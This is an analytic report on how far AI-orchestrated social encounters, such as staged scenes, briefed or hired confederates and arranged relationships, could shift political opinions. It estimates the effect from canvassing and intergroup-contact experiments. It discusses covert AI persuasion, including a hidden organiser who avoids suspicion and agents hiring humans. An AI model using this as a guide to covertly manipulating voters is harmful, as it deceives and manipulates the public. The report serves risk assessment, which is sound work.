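# How much could AI-orchestrated social encounters shift political opinions?

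## What an orchestrated encounter is and what has to be estimated

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think about policies, candidates, parties or one another. Most of it is done through messages such as speeches, leaflets, advertisements and, in the past few years, conversations with AI chatbots. But people also pick up views from neighbours, colleagues and friends, so anyone who could decide whom they meet would have some influence over which views they hear. Social scientists have studied parts of this for decades by sending canvassers to doors, bringing members of rival groups together and staging small scenes in public places. The question is newly relevant because AI software can now do much of the planning.

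An orchestrated encounter is a real-world meeting or scene that a third party (the organiser) arranges to change the views of someone in it (the target). The organiser may be an AI system or people using one. A confederate is a person whom an organiser, or a researcher running an experiment, places in the scene without the target knowing.

In a chatbot conversation, by contrast, the AI does the talking itself, and the target can close the window. An advertisement shows many people the same message for a few seconds each. Ordinary political organising is harder to distinguish from an orchestrated encounter. A canvasser's visit technically meets the definition, since a campaign sends the canvasser to change the mind of whoever opens the door. But the canvasser names the campaign and goes door to door, whereas the organiser of an orchestrated encounter can design it around one person and stay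 hidden. Because of this overlap, canvassing experiments are relevant evidence.

Such borrowed evidence is needed because no published experiment appears to have measured how far opinions move when an AI arranges the encounter. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) can already arrange one. In June 2025 four agents spent weeks emailing venues, built a website and a sign-up form, and recruited a human host for an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came, well short of the agents' goal of 100.

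### The four levers

The organiser can choose who meets whom. At a community dinner, for example, a host might seat an undecided resident between two supporters of a housing scheme. Nobody at the table has instructions, and everyone says what they think.

A second way to shape an encounter is to brief or hire the person the target meets. A volunteer about to discuss a school tax with a neighbour might first get notes on what that neighbour cares about. Hiring has become easier through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in 2026, where AI agents search profiles by skill, location and price, post tasks and pay for the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks, by the platform's own count, though the tasks were small, such as checking that a shop address exists or holding up a street sign for a photo. *Security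 Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the site's paid tasks and traced 99 of them to software channels rather than to a person typing into the website. It also found several kinds of abuse, including impersonation. These sources don't measure persuasion, but they show that software can pay a stranger to go to a particular place.

The organiser can also stage a scene for the target to overhear. For example, two confederates at a bus stop might talk warmly about a refugee family without ever addressing the target. This changes the target's impression of what other people think.

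The last lever is to sustain a relationship. For example, the organiser introduces the target to a running partner, the two meet every week for a year, and politics comes up now and then. This lever is the slowest and takes the most human hours, and the best-known argument for worry is based on it.

### The argument for worry and the sceptical reply

That argument comes from *Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021). Barnes accepts that brief political messages do little. Canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects if any, measured effects of propaganda are perhaps one or two points of vote share, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But friends and partners probably shape people's views much more than messages do. Persuaders can't exploit this because personal attention is scarce, and no campaign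 can provide a charismatic partner for each of a million voters. An AI that people talk to every day could supply that attention, and might then influence them about as much as an opinionated partner would.

The weak step is the claim about friends and partners, for which Barnes admits data are hard to get. Friends do tend to agree, but people also choose friends who already agree with them. The argument is also hard to apply to orchestrated encounters. Barnes had in mind an AI companion, which costs almost nothing per hour, whereas an orchestrated encounter needs a human being, whose attention is scarce. AI saves effort only in the preparation, which involves finding the right two people, working out what one of them cares about, and scheduling the meetings.

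The "Coach" that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI developments, imagined in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) fits the case better. It is one of six kinds of persuasion technology the essay lists, and it never speaks to the target. A human persuader gives it the conversation so far and whatever else is known about the target, and it advises on what to say next. Kokotajlo added that a system too clumsy to hold a good conversation might still coach a person well, and that making requests 30% more likely to succeed would already matter a great deal. The 30% is a supposition, and he labelled the whole essay speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, with defences improving alongside them.

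Sceptics reply that people resist influence from parties they do not trust. Barnes argues from evolution that ancestors whom strangers could easily manipulate would have fared badly, so easy tricks for changing minds should be rare. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that disagrees with the sceptics, reports a social version of their argument, that societies notice new methods of influence and push back.

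Experiments give the reply partial support. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that showing people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds gave them some protection. Simply knowing that the speaker is an AI may not protect them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the same chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. So wariness seems to depend more on suspecting a purpose than on knowing whether the speaker is a human or an AI.

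If that is right, the sceptical reply is somewhat weaker against orchestrated encounters, because the target never meets the organiser whose purpose the encounter serves, and the dinner guest in the next seat is who they appear to be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* raises a similar objection about AI advisers, arguing that people will have good practical reasons to trust them, so distrust may never arise. But an organiser who must avoid suspicion cannot force the subject into the conversation. An experiment that measured the loss from this constraint also shows how to read the units in which researchers report persuasion.

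### Units and conversions

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot for everyday use. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. After eight weeks, 40% of the people assigned to that version had never seen the subject mentioned, despite changes to the platform meant to create more openings.

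The researchers still counted that 40%. They found an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to the intervention, including those it never reached. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much answers vary in a population. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 0.10 SD is 2.5 points. Researchers report effects in SDs so they can compare studies that asked different questions on different scales.

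Dividing the effect on everyone assigned (0.034 SD) by the share reached (0.60) gives an effect of about 0.057 SD on those reached. This assumes that assignment did not affect people who never saw a mention, which is reasonable here. The result is still the effect of a passing mention rather than a conversation. When Velez and colleagues gave another group a single openly persuasive chat about basic income, views moved by 0.36 SD.

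Election officials think in percentage points, the unit for a change in the share of people who hold a view or vote a certain way. Converting SDs to points requires a model. Suppose opinions on a policy follow a bell curve and everyone above some cut-off supports it. When opinion is evenly split, the cut-off is at the middle of the curve, where the curve is highest, at 0.399 per SD. Shifting the whole curve by 0.10 SD then moves 0.10 × 0.399, or about 4% of people, across the cut-off. If the SD is instead calculated from yes-or-no answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share in support. At an even split that is 0.5, so 0.10 SD is 5 points. As a rule of thumb, then, 0.10 SD is 4 to 5 points near an even split and less further from it.

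| Support before the shift | Points gained from 0.10 SD, bell-curve model | Points gained from 0.10 SD, yes-or-no SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The rule for converting SDs to points can mislead because the conversion depends on the survey item. It would turn the 0.36 SD effect found by Velez and colleagues into 14 to 18 points, but the measured change on their question about a payment of $1,500 a month was 21 points. The SD figure is for an index of three questions, while the point figure is for only one of them. They also counted neutral answers as opposition, so a person who moved from neutral to mild support counted as a full convert. The choice of item can even change how durable an effect looks. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's initial effect on a three-question scale remained after five weeks. Measured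 as the share of people supporting one of the three policies, the effect fell from about 13 points to about 5, so 38% remained.

The word "point" can also mislead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports effects in percentage points, meaning movement in average agreement on a 0–100 scale. That average can rise by five points without five people in a hundred changing sides, so these effects need converting before anyone compares them with a vote share.

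### The estimating formula

The quantity to estimate is the change in a whole population's opinion at some later date, such as polling day. It is a product of five factors:

**population shift = share targeted × delivery rate × effect per delivered encounter × persistence × spillover multiplier**

or, in symbols, ΔY = S × D × E × P × M.

S is the fraction of the population the organiser tries to reach. D, the delivery rate, is the fraction of those targets whose encounter takes place and touches on the intended subject; a dinner where nobody mentions housing counts as a failure. E is the average change in opinion among targets whose encounter met both conditions, in SDs or points. P, persistence, is the fraction of that change that remains at the later date. M adjusts for spillover, the change that targets pass on to other people. It equals 1 if targets influence nobody and exceeds 1 if they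 persuade friends. It would fall below 1 if discovery of the campaign turned others against the cause.

Chen and colleagues made this kind of calculation for chatbots, building on an older division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 held a conversation of at least two statements, a delivery rate of 0.9%. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 points (E and P together) and ignoring spillover, they estimated a gain of 57,000 votes, or 0.04 of a percentage point among the adults shown the advertisement. In the survey experiment, the same conversation had moved paid participants' support by 13 points when measured immediately afterward.

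The population shift will rarely exceed E × M, however capable the organiser, because the other multipliers are S and D, which cannot exceed 1, and P, which rarely does.

An intention-to-treat effect already includes the delivery rate, so an analyst who enters it as E and then multiplies by D counts the missed encounters twice. The formula also treats the factors as independent. The product of the averages will be too low if the people who accept invitations from strangers are also the easiest to persuade, and too high if they are people who already agree. For a sustained relationship, it makes sense for E to measure the effect of the whole relationship, because adding up the effects of its meetings would assume that the fortieth meeting moves the target as much as the first.

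### Four outcomes to keep apart

The "votes" in the calculation by Chen and colleagues began as answers to a question about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Treating the one as the other is common, and it is risky. At least four outcomes go under the name of political opinion or influence:

- **Policy views** are support for or opposition to a measure. Ideological polarization, the movement of political views towards the extremes, is a change of this kind.
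- **Vote choice** is which candidate, party or referendum option a person picks. A voter can change their mind about tuition fees and stay with the same party.
- **Feelings about a group** are warmth or hostility towards, say, immigrants or supporters of another party. Affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, belongs here.
- **Turnout** is whether a person votes at all.

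*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a conversation can affect attitudes and actions differently. AI models urged British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petitions by only 0.15 SD. Across versions of the AI, effects on attitudes and on signing were only weakly correlated (0.05 for 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 for eight in the second), though so few data points could hide a moderate link. The clearer evidence is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Signing a petition online is easier than going to a polling station, so the size of the effect does not carry over to turnout,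 but the pattern of persuading non-supporters and mobilising supporters probably does.

The difference also affects an election's margin. In a two-candidate race, a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one.

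## The effect of one conversation with a canvasser

Canvassing experiments provide the first possible estimate of E, the effect per delivered encounter, but their results depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Shortly before a general election, a canvasser hardly ever changes which candidate an American votes for. Some conversations do shift views on issues modestly, and the shift can last for months.

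### Votes in American general elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the fullest evidence on vote choice. It collects 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertisements. Kalla and Broockman also asked other researchers for unpublished results, because studies that find no effect are often never published. Where they could, they used the effect on people the campaign had actually reached, so that unanswered doors wouldn't dilute the estimates.

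When the contact came within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter persuaded in 800. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55.

Much of the precision in that average came from studies of mail and advertising. Only eight studies measured personal contact, and their average effect was −2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.7. So Kalla and Broockman ran nine more with Working America, a canvassing organisation tied to the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. Seven were randomised experiments. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters the canvassers had reached and voters they hadn't, which requires stronger assumptions. The canvassers already tailored their message to each voter by asking which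 issue mattered most to them and then explaining the candidates' records on it.

One conversation with a canvasser had no detectable effect on how people voted. The randomised experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had a pooled effect of −0.005 SD. Six of the nine new studies covered those months, and combining them with older studies of personal contact near an election gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

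Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organisation moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016. Voters had not grown tired of visits either, since the vast majority had received no other visit from someone trying to persuade them. Kalla and Broockman point instead to the party label. By the autumn, voters have heard most of what they care to remember, and they can tell from the label which side they are on. Persuasion works better when the ballot has no party labels. Experiments on ballot measures found an average effect of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0), although about half of those estimates came from a single study of mailings. The average effect in primaries was 4.5 points, but the interval included zero.

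Kalla and Broockman allow two exceptions to the average of zero. One arises when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign spends heavily to find voters who would object to it. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its view, telling them that their Republican senator did not reliably share it. This shifted the vote by 3.9 points. In Ohio in 2016, Working America used an early experiment to learn who responded to its canvassers and then concentrated on those people, with an estimated effect of 2.75 points in the presidential race. The researchers warn that such results could be flukes because so many studies found no effect.

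Finding these voters took experiments as well as a good database. In North Carolina, black voters reacted well to a leaflet about the governor and white voters reacted badly, which the organisation learned only by running the experiment. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, puts the gain from this kind of targeting at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Those gains are relative to canvassing guided by polls and intuition, not to no contact, so they can't be used as E. But they suggest that an organiser who chooses targets from personal data alone may choose badly.

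The other exception is early persuasion. Months before an election, campaign contact often works if researchers measure the effect at once. Four studies followed it further, with these effects in percentage points:

| Type of contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
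| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington State legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television effect disappeared within a week. The Ohio canvassers visited in late August and early September, and the gain had disappeared by election day in November. The later measurements have standard errors between 1.4 and 3.4 points, so no single row is enough to prove complete decay. The evidence for it is the pattern across the rows and the fact that repeating the same contact late in the campaign did not work.

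A much larger experiment suggests that persuasion early in a campaign may fade more slowly. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) reports that volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign attempted about 350,000 calls across 19 states in January and February 2012. Any volunteer who turned up could make calls, and callers read out the talking points they believed in most. Among people who later answered a survey, 38% of those on the call list had taken the call. Taking the call raised support for Obama against Mitt Romney by 5.3 points a few days later. After six to ten weeks, 81% of the effect remained, and after about twelve weeks Nickerson could detect none. But the standard errors on both later estimates exceed 4 points, so it is uncertain whether the effect lasted that long or later disappeared. The calls also came about nine months before the vote, when Romney was not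 yet the nominee.

A possible exception closer to polling day is the 2020 campaign by the advocacy group People's Action, which used the longer style of conversation described below to talk to voters about Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Common Dreams' *Groundbreaking Study Shows 'Deep Listening' Over 100 Times More Effective in Winning* (2020) quotes Kalla and Broockman as saying it produced "meaningful increases in Biden's vote margin". The headline's ratio is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because if ordinary campaigning persuades one voter in 800, almost any real effect will be a large multiple of that.

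### Why visits won votes in France

The strongest contrary evidence is from the 2012 French presidential election, when about 80,000 volunteers for the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, knocked on five million doors. Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, randomised the visits by precinct and used official results, so the findings do not depend on survey answers. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, the visits raised Hollande's share by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. Turnout did not change, which implies that canvassers won over people who would have voted anyway. Nationally, the visits accounted for about a quarter of Hollande's winning margin (0.8 of 3.2 points).

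These figures come from only 791 of the campaign's 3,260 territories, the ones where canvassers kept to the randomised list. Across all the territories, Pons found no significant effect on any outcome. The full sample should show a somewhat smaller effect, because canvassers who ignored the list may have visited both groups of precincts at similar rates. But territories that followed instructions may also have had better canvassers, so the 3-point effect may not hold for the whole campaign. The choice of sample also affected which candidates seemed to lose votes. In *The determinants of political behavior*, an earlier analysis of 22,500 precincts, Pons reported that the far-right candidate lost support. In the published results, the far right was unaffected, while Nicolas Sarkozy and another right-wing candidate lost votes.

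The effect seems to have lasted. In the American Economic Association's 2018 interview *Winning votes, one conversation at a time*, Pons said that nearly all of it survived to the parliamentary elections a month later and about half to the European elections of 2014. J-PAL reports gains of 0.94 and 0.73 points in the two parliamentary rounds and 0.37 in 2014, which looks like a much steeper fall from 3.24. The most likely explanation is that these later figures average over every household in the chosen precincts, including those that canvassers never reached. The 2014 gain is 39% to 51% of the parliamentary gains, which fits Pons's account.

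Visits may have won votes in France and not in the United States partly because they were a novelty to French voters. Most of the French voters had never met a canvasser, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Door-to-door canvassing campaigns can sway voter decisions*, and Pons thinks the surprise visit persuaded people that the Socialists were well organised and interested in them. Party loyalty is also weaker in France, where there are more parties to move between, so more voters are open to persuasion late in a campaign. Across 62 elections in ten countries, Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, found that 17% to 29% of voters made up their minds in the last two months. The use of official results does not explain the difference between France and the United States, because American experiments that also used precinct results averaged −0.02 points.

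However, voters are not easier to persuade everywhere in Europe. In *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*, Cantoni and Pons (2020) randomly assigned 26,000 voters to a visit from a council candidate, a visit from a canvasser, or no visit during Italy's 2014 municipal elections. Candidates who visited voters gained votes, but only at the expense of other candidates on their own list. This resembles the American pattern, in which voters change their choice more readily when they can stay with their party.

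If Pons is right about novelty, the French result is a poor guide to orchestrated encounters. A visit can make a party look energetic and attentive only if the voter knows the party sent the visitor, which a hidden organiser would conceal. The French figure also includes anyone whom visited voters then persuaded in the same precinct, so applying a full spillover multiplier to it would count some of the spillover twice.

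### How deep canvassing works

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation, at the door or by phone, in which both sides exchange personal stories. It grew out of campaigns for same-sex marriage, and its first famous result was false. In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute talk with a gay canvasser had changed attitudes for at least nine months. The Assembly reports that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, could not reproduce the study and listed their concerns, after which Green asked for a retraction. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015, and its numbers should not be used in an estimate. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), LaCour admitted falsifying some details, including about data collection. PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports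 that LaCour denied the claims against the study but said the original data no longer existed.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the method themselves in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and local groups feared a backlash. Each conversation took about ten minutes. The canvasser first told the voter that the law might come up for a vote, asked for their opinion, and played a video with arguments on both sides. The canvasser also explained what "transgender" means, and canvassers who were transgender said so. Next, the canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and invited the voter to use that experience to understand what transgender people go through. At the end, the voter said whether and how the conversation had changed their mind.

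The effect of a conversation is hard to measure because many people on a canvasser's list never open the door. Comparing everyone on the list with a control group underestimates the effect, while comparing people who open the door with people who don't mixes the effect of the conversation with existing differences between them. To solve this problem, canvassers also visited the control group, but talked to them about recycling as a placebo. The researchers could then compare the people who had opened the door in each group.

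They first invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. Of these, 1,825 completed it and entered the experiment, and 501 later answered the door when canvassers visited. Follow-up surveys mixed the relevant questions with dozens of others, so that people would not connect them with the visit.

The conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel about a group. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The broader index of acceptance was still higher three months after the visit. Canvassers who were not transgender were also effective.

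Broockman and Kalla found no difference between the groups in support for the law three days or three weeks after the visit. They suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", and they registered that suspicion before adding a definition to the six-week survey. In that survey, support was 0.36 points higher, on a scale from −3 to +3, among people who had had the conversation. It was still higher immediately after both groups watched an advertisement attacking such laws. The evidence that the conversation changed feelings about transgender people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed support for the law.

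### Six deep-canvassing effects

Miami turned out to be the high point. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes Through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested the approach on attitudes to immigrants and, again, to transgender people. Two further immigration experiments appear in Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, which tried to separate the kinds of storytelling and favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. With a third colleague, the two also tested conversations about abortion in Maine. A common method of analysis gives these effects:

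| Issue | Place | People analysed | Effect (SD) | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | Miami, Florida | 429 | 0.207 | 3 months |
| Immigration | California, Tennessee | 1,079 | 0.101 | at least 4 months |
| Transgender people | Georgia, Florida, Ohio, Arizona | 1,044 | 0.095 | — |
| Immigration | Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania | 1,738 | 0.112 | — |
| Immigration | California, Tennessee | 529 | 0.100 | — |
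| Abortion | Maine | 680 | 0.061 | — |

The median effect in the table is 0.10 SD. Weighting the experiments by sample size gives 0.107 SD, or 0.098 without Miami. The Miami figure stands out partly because its sample was the smallest, and small samples produce more extreme results in both directions. It is also probably an early effect, since its sample size of 429 matches the number of people who answered the survey three days after the visit. Kalla and Broockman's estimates in the 2020 paper are slightly lower than those in the table, at 0.08 SD for the first immigration experiment and about 0.08 and 0.04 SD for the other two.

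The true average could be even lower. At least one other canvassing experiment by the same researchers found no effect, and the list omits it because it lacks records of who the canvassers were. Broockman and Kalla also co-authored the papers on all six experiments, which all concerned either abortion or a group that people may feel prejudice towards. A conversation about a transport tax, for example, leaves less room for a personal story.

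The newest studies give no reason to raise the figure. In *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026), canvassers visited voters in Broome County, New York, after the 2016 election. They argued gently for or against limits on campaign finance, or talked about fracking as a placebo. The arguments against limits may have increased support for them. Voters who heard arguments against their own view also came to see the issue as more important, and that effect was still present four to seven months later. So E could be negative, at least when a canvasser argues instead of listening. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) extends deep canvassing to criminal justice and describes it as no panacea.

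An AI can also conduct the conversation. *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,108 American adults in which deep canvassing by an AI reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD compared with a chat about smartphones. That is close to the results for human canvassers, but the researchers measured prejudice immediately after the conversation, when effects tend to be largest.

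### Values to carry forward

For vote choice in a contested general election between candidates with party labels, the best estimate of E is about zero. A reasonable high value is 1.7 points, the top of the interval for personal contact near an American election. The 3-point effect found in France applies only where party loyalties are weak and political visits are rare.

One conversation with a canvasser shifts attitudes on an issue by about 0.10 SD, or 4 to 5 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. The average effect for ballot measures, 3.2 points, is not far below that, even though it comes from different campaigns and largely from mail. The 0.10 SD figure applies to people who opened the door and had the conversation, and it was mostly measured soon afterwards. It must therefore be reduced to account for people who are never reached and for fading over time. It also assumes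 a trained canvasser who can raise the subject directly, which an organiser trying to avoid suspicion may not be able to arrange.

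## The effect of meeting members of another group

Some of the canvassers in Miami were transgender, so the voters who met them both had a structured conversation about prejudice and met a member of the group under discussion. Many social psychologists believe that such a meeting can change attitudes by itself. If so, an organiser would only need to bring the right people together, without a script or trained canvassers. Experiments do find an effect, but it is smaller than researchers long believed, and people warm to those they have met more than to the group as a whole.

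### The contact hypothesis

Intergroup contact is interaction, usually face to face, between members of distinct social groups. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice under four conditions:

- The groups have equal status within the situation.
- They share a common goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

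A mixed football team with a respected coach meets all four. A wealthy household's dealings with its cleaner meet few of them.

Allport's student Thomas Pettigrew later described how contact might work. People discover that some of their beliefs about the other group are wrong, bring their attitudes into line with their own friendly behaviour, make friends, and start to question their own group's habits. In *Intergroup Contact Theory* (1998), Pettigrew also wrote that the main obstacle to testing the idea is that prejudiced people avoid contact. If people with immigrant friends think well of immigrants, the friendships may be a result of their views rather than the cause.

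### How the estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.08

For years the standard figure came from *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006). The paper combined the results of 515 studies, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries, and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts the size of a correlation, r, into a difference in SDs, d, which here is 0.43 SD. Near an even split, that would be at least 17 percentage points.

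Only 5% of the studies were true experiments. Because self-selection could bias the results, Pettigrew and Tropp looked separately at studies whose participants had no choice about the contact. The correlation was stronger in those studies, at −0.28, and stronger still in the true experiments, at −0.34. Most of their checks for missing studies were also reassuring. But when they used one method to adjust for unpublished small studies with weak results, the overall relationship was no longer significant, though a modest one remained in studies with good control groups.

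Paluck, Green and Green (2019) restricted the evidence to 27 experiments that measured prejudice after a delay. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 SD, close to the earlier estimate, but the less precise experiments found larger effects. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, notes that the average was 0.016 SD in the three experiments with preregistered analysis plans.

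This pattern is a symptom of publication bias, the tendency for studies with statistically significant results to be published more often than others. In an experiment with 50 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.20 SD, so only an estimate above roughly 0.4 SD is significant. If journals publish only significant positive results, the published estimates from studies this small will average more than 0.4 SD even when the true effect is 0.08 SD. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold drops to about 0.09 SD, so a large study can be published with a much smaller estimate.

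Selective reporting inflates results within a single study, and it can happen without bad faith. Researchers who measured ten outcomes can write their paper around the one that changed most, or try several statistical models and keep the one that gives a significant result.

By 2024 the economist Gwen-Jirō Clochard had collected 44 papers, which found an average effect of 0.22 SD. Less precise studies again showed larger effects. The 13 pre-registered studies, whose researchers had publicly posted their plans in advance, averaged about 0.13 SD.

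Lowe limited his meta-analysis to pre-registered experiments. He went through 2,483 entries in three public registries and identified 53 experiments that had randomised contact between real groups. He found results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. From each he took only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary, even if the published paper emphasised others. He had no results for the other 12 experiments, so some bias could remain. But the less precise experiments did not show larger effects, and results did not cluster just above the threshold for significance.

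Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 SD, enough to raise support for something from 50% to 54%. This estimate comes from comparing people who did the same activity in mixed or separate groups, such as mixed or single-religion sports teams. When researchers compared a mixed programme with no programme, the average was 0.13 SD, because participants also got training, lectures or a good time. For an orchestrated encounter, the 0.08 SD figure fits an organiser who changes the guest list of a dinner that would have happened anyway, and the 0.13 SD figure fits one who creates the dinner.

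Much of the fall comes from a change in the rules for what counts. Lowe's and Clochard's collections share 13 studies, for which the average effect was 0.12 SD under Clochard's coding and 0.04 SD under Lowe's.

However, the estimates have not fallen steadily. *Contact Interventions* (2022), an early version of Clochard's work, put the average effect at 0.33 SD. The newest version, *Reducing Prejudice* (2026), puts it at 0.29 SD. It covers 61 papers on in-person contact, most of them not pre-registered.

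| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect (SD) | Pre-registered studies only (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, 5% of them experiments | 0.43 | — |
| Paluck, Green and Green, 2019 | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Clochard, 2024 | 44 papers | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 experiments | 0.08 alone, 0.13 bundled | the same |
| Clochard, 2026 | 61 papers | 0.29 | 0.15 |

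The last column is the one to use. Its figures range only from 0.08 to 0.15 SD, apart from the 2019 figure, which is based on three experiments.

### What a new programme could expect

The average effect is 0.08 SD, but Lowe estimates that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.1 SD. Allowing for that variation and for uncertainty about the average, a new programme of contact alone has a 95% chance of an effect between roughly −0.2 and 0.35 SD. Where opinion is split almost evenly, that range runs from a loss of 8 to 10 percentage points to a gain of 14 to 18. About three programmes in four should have a positive effect.

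For a large campaign, the spread of effects across designs matters as much as the average. If an organiser repeats one design a thousand times, the result depends on that design's effect, which could be negative. Using many different designs will bring the overall effect nearer the average.

More contact does not reliably produce a larger effect. Among in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions and lasted at least four hours, the average effect of contact alone was only 0.05 SD. The most intensive cases come from the Norwegian army, which randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. Recruits had equal rank, common tasks and officers to enforce cooperation. Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017) found that soldiers who lived with members of ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic. Living together did not change their views on immigrants'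 welfare rights or on whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In a second experiment, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) found that men who had shared rooms with women held more egalitarian views at first, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

Studies in more ordinary settings than boot camp found similar results. Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023), in *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, randomised the seating of 2,395 pupils in 39 Hungarian schools. Sitting beside a classmate from another ethnic group for well over 100 hours had no detectable effect on discrimination. In Afghanistan, Zhou and Lyall (2025) found that more than 300 hours of job training alongside migrants did not change local people's attitudes or behaviour towards them.

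Contact can also do harm. The risk is best known where Allport's conditions are missing, as in Ryan Enos's experiment with Spanish-speaking strangers on train platforms, but it exists under good conditions too. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025), in *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, placed Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in mixed or single-nationality classes for a 12-week support programme. According to Lowe, who describes an earlier draft, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice two weeks after the programme but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, mostly because Lebanese participants stayed away. The researchers suspect that the teenagers had had enough contact for a while.

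An organiser of dinners or sports clubs has less control over participants than an army or a school does because, unlike recruits, dinner guests can leave early. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, conclude from a meta-analysis that bad contact has a stronger influence than good contact, especially when people are able and inclined to opt out.

### Warming to teammates but not to the whole group

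Contact often makes people friends, but whether the friendship changes their view of the other group is much less certain. Lowe calls this the generalisation problem.

The clearest example is Salma Mousa's 2020 experiment in Iraq, in which Christian amateur footballers were randomly assigned, after the war against Islamic State, to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from the all-Christian teams. But Mousa detected no change in their behaviour away from the pitch, measured by whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul, attended a mixed social event or donated to a mixed charity.

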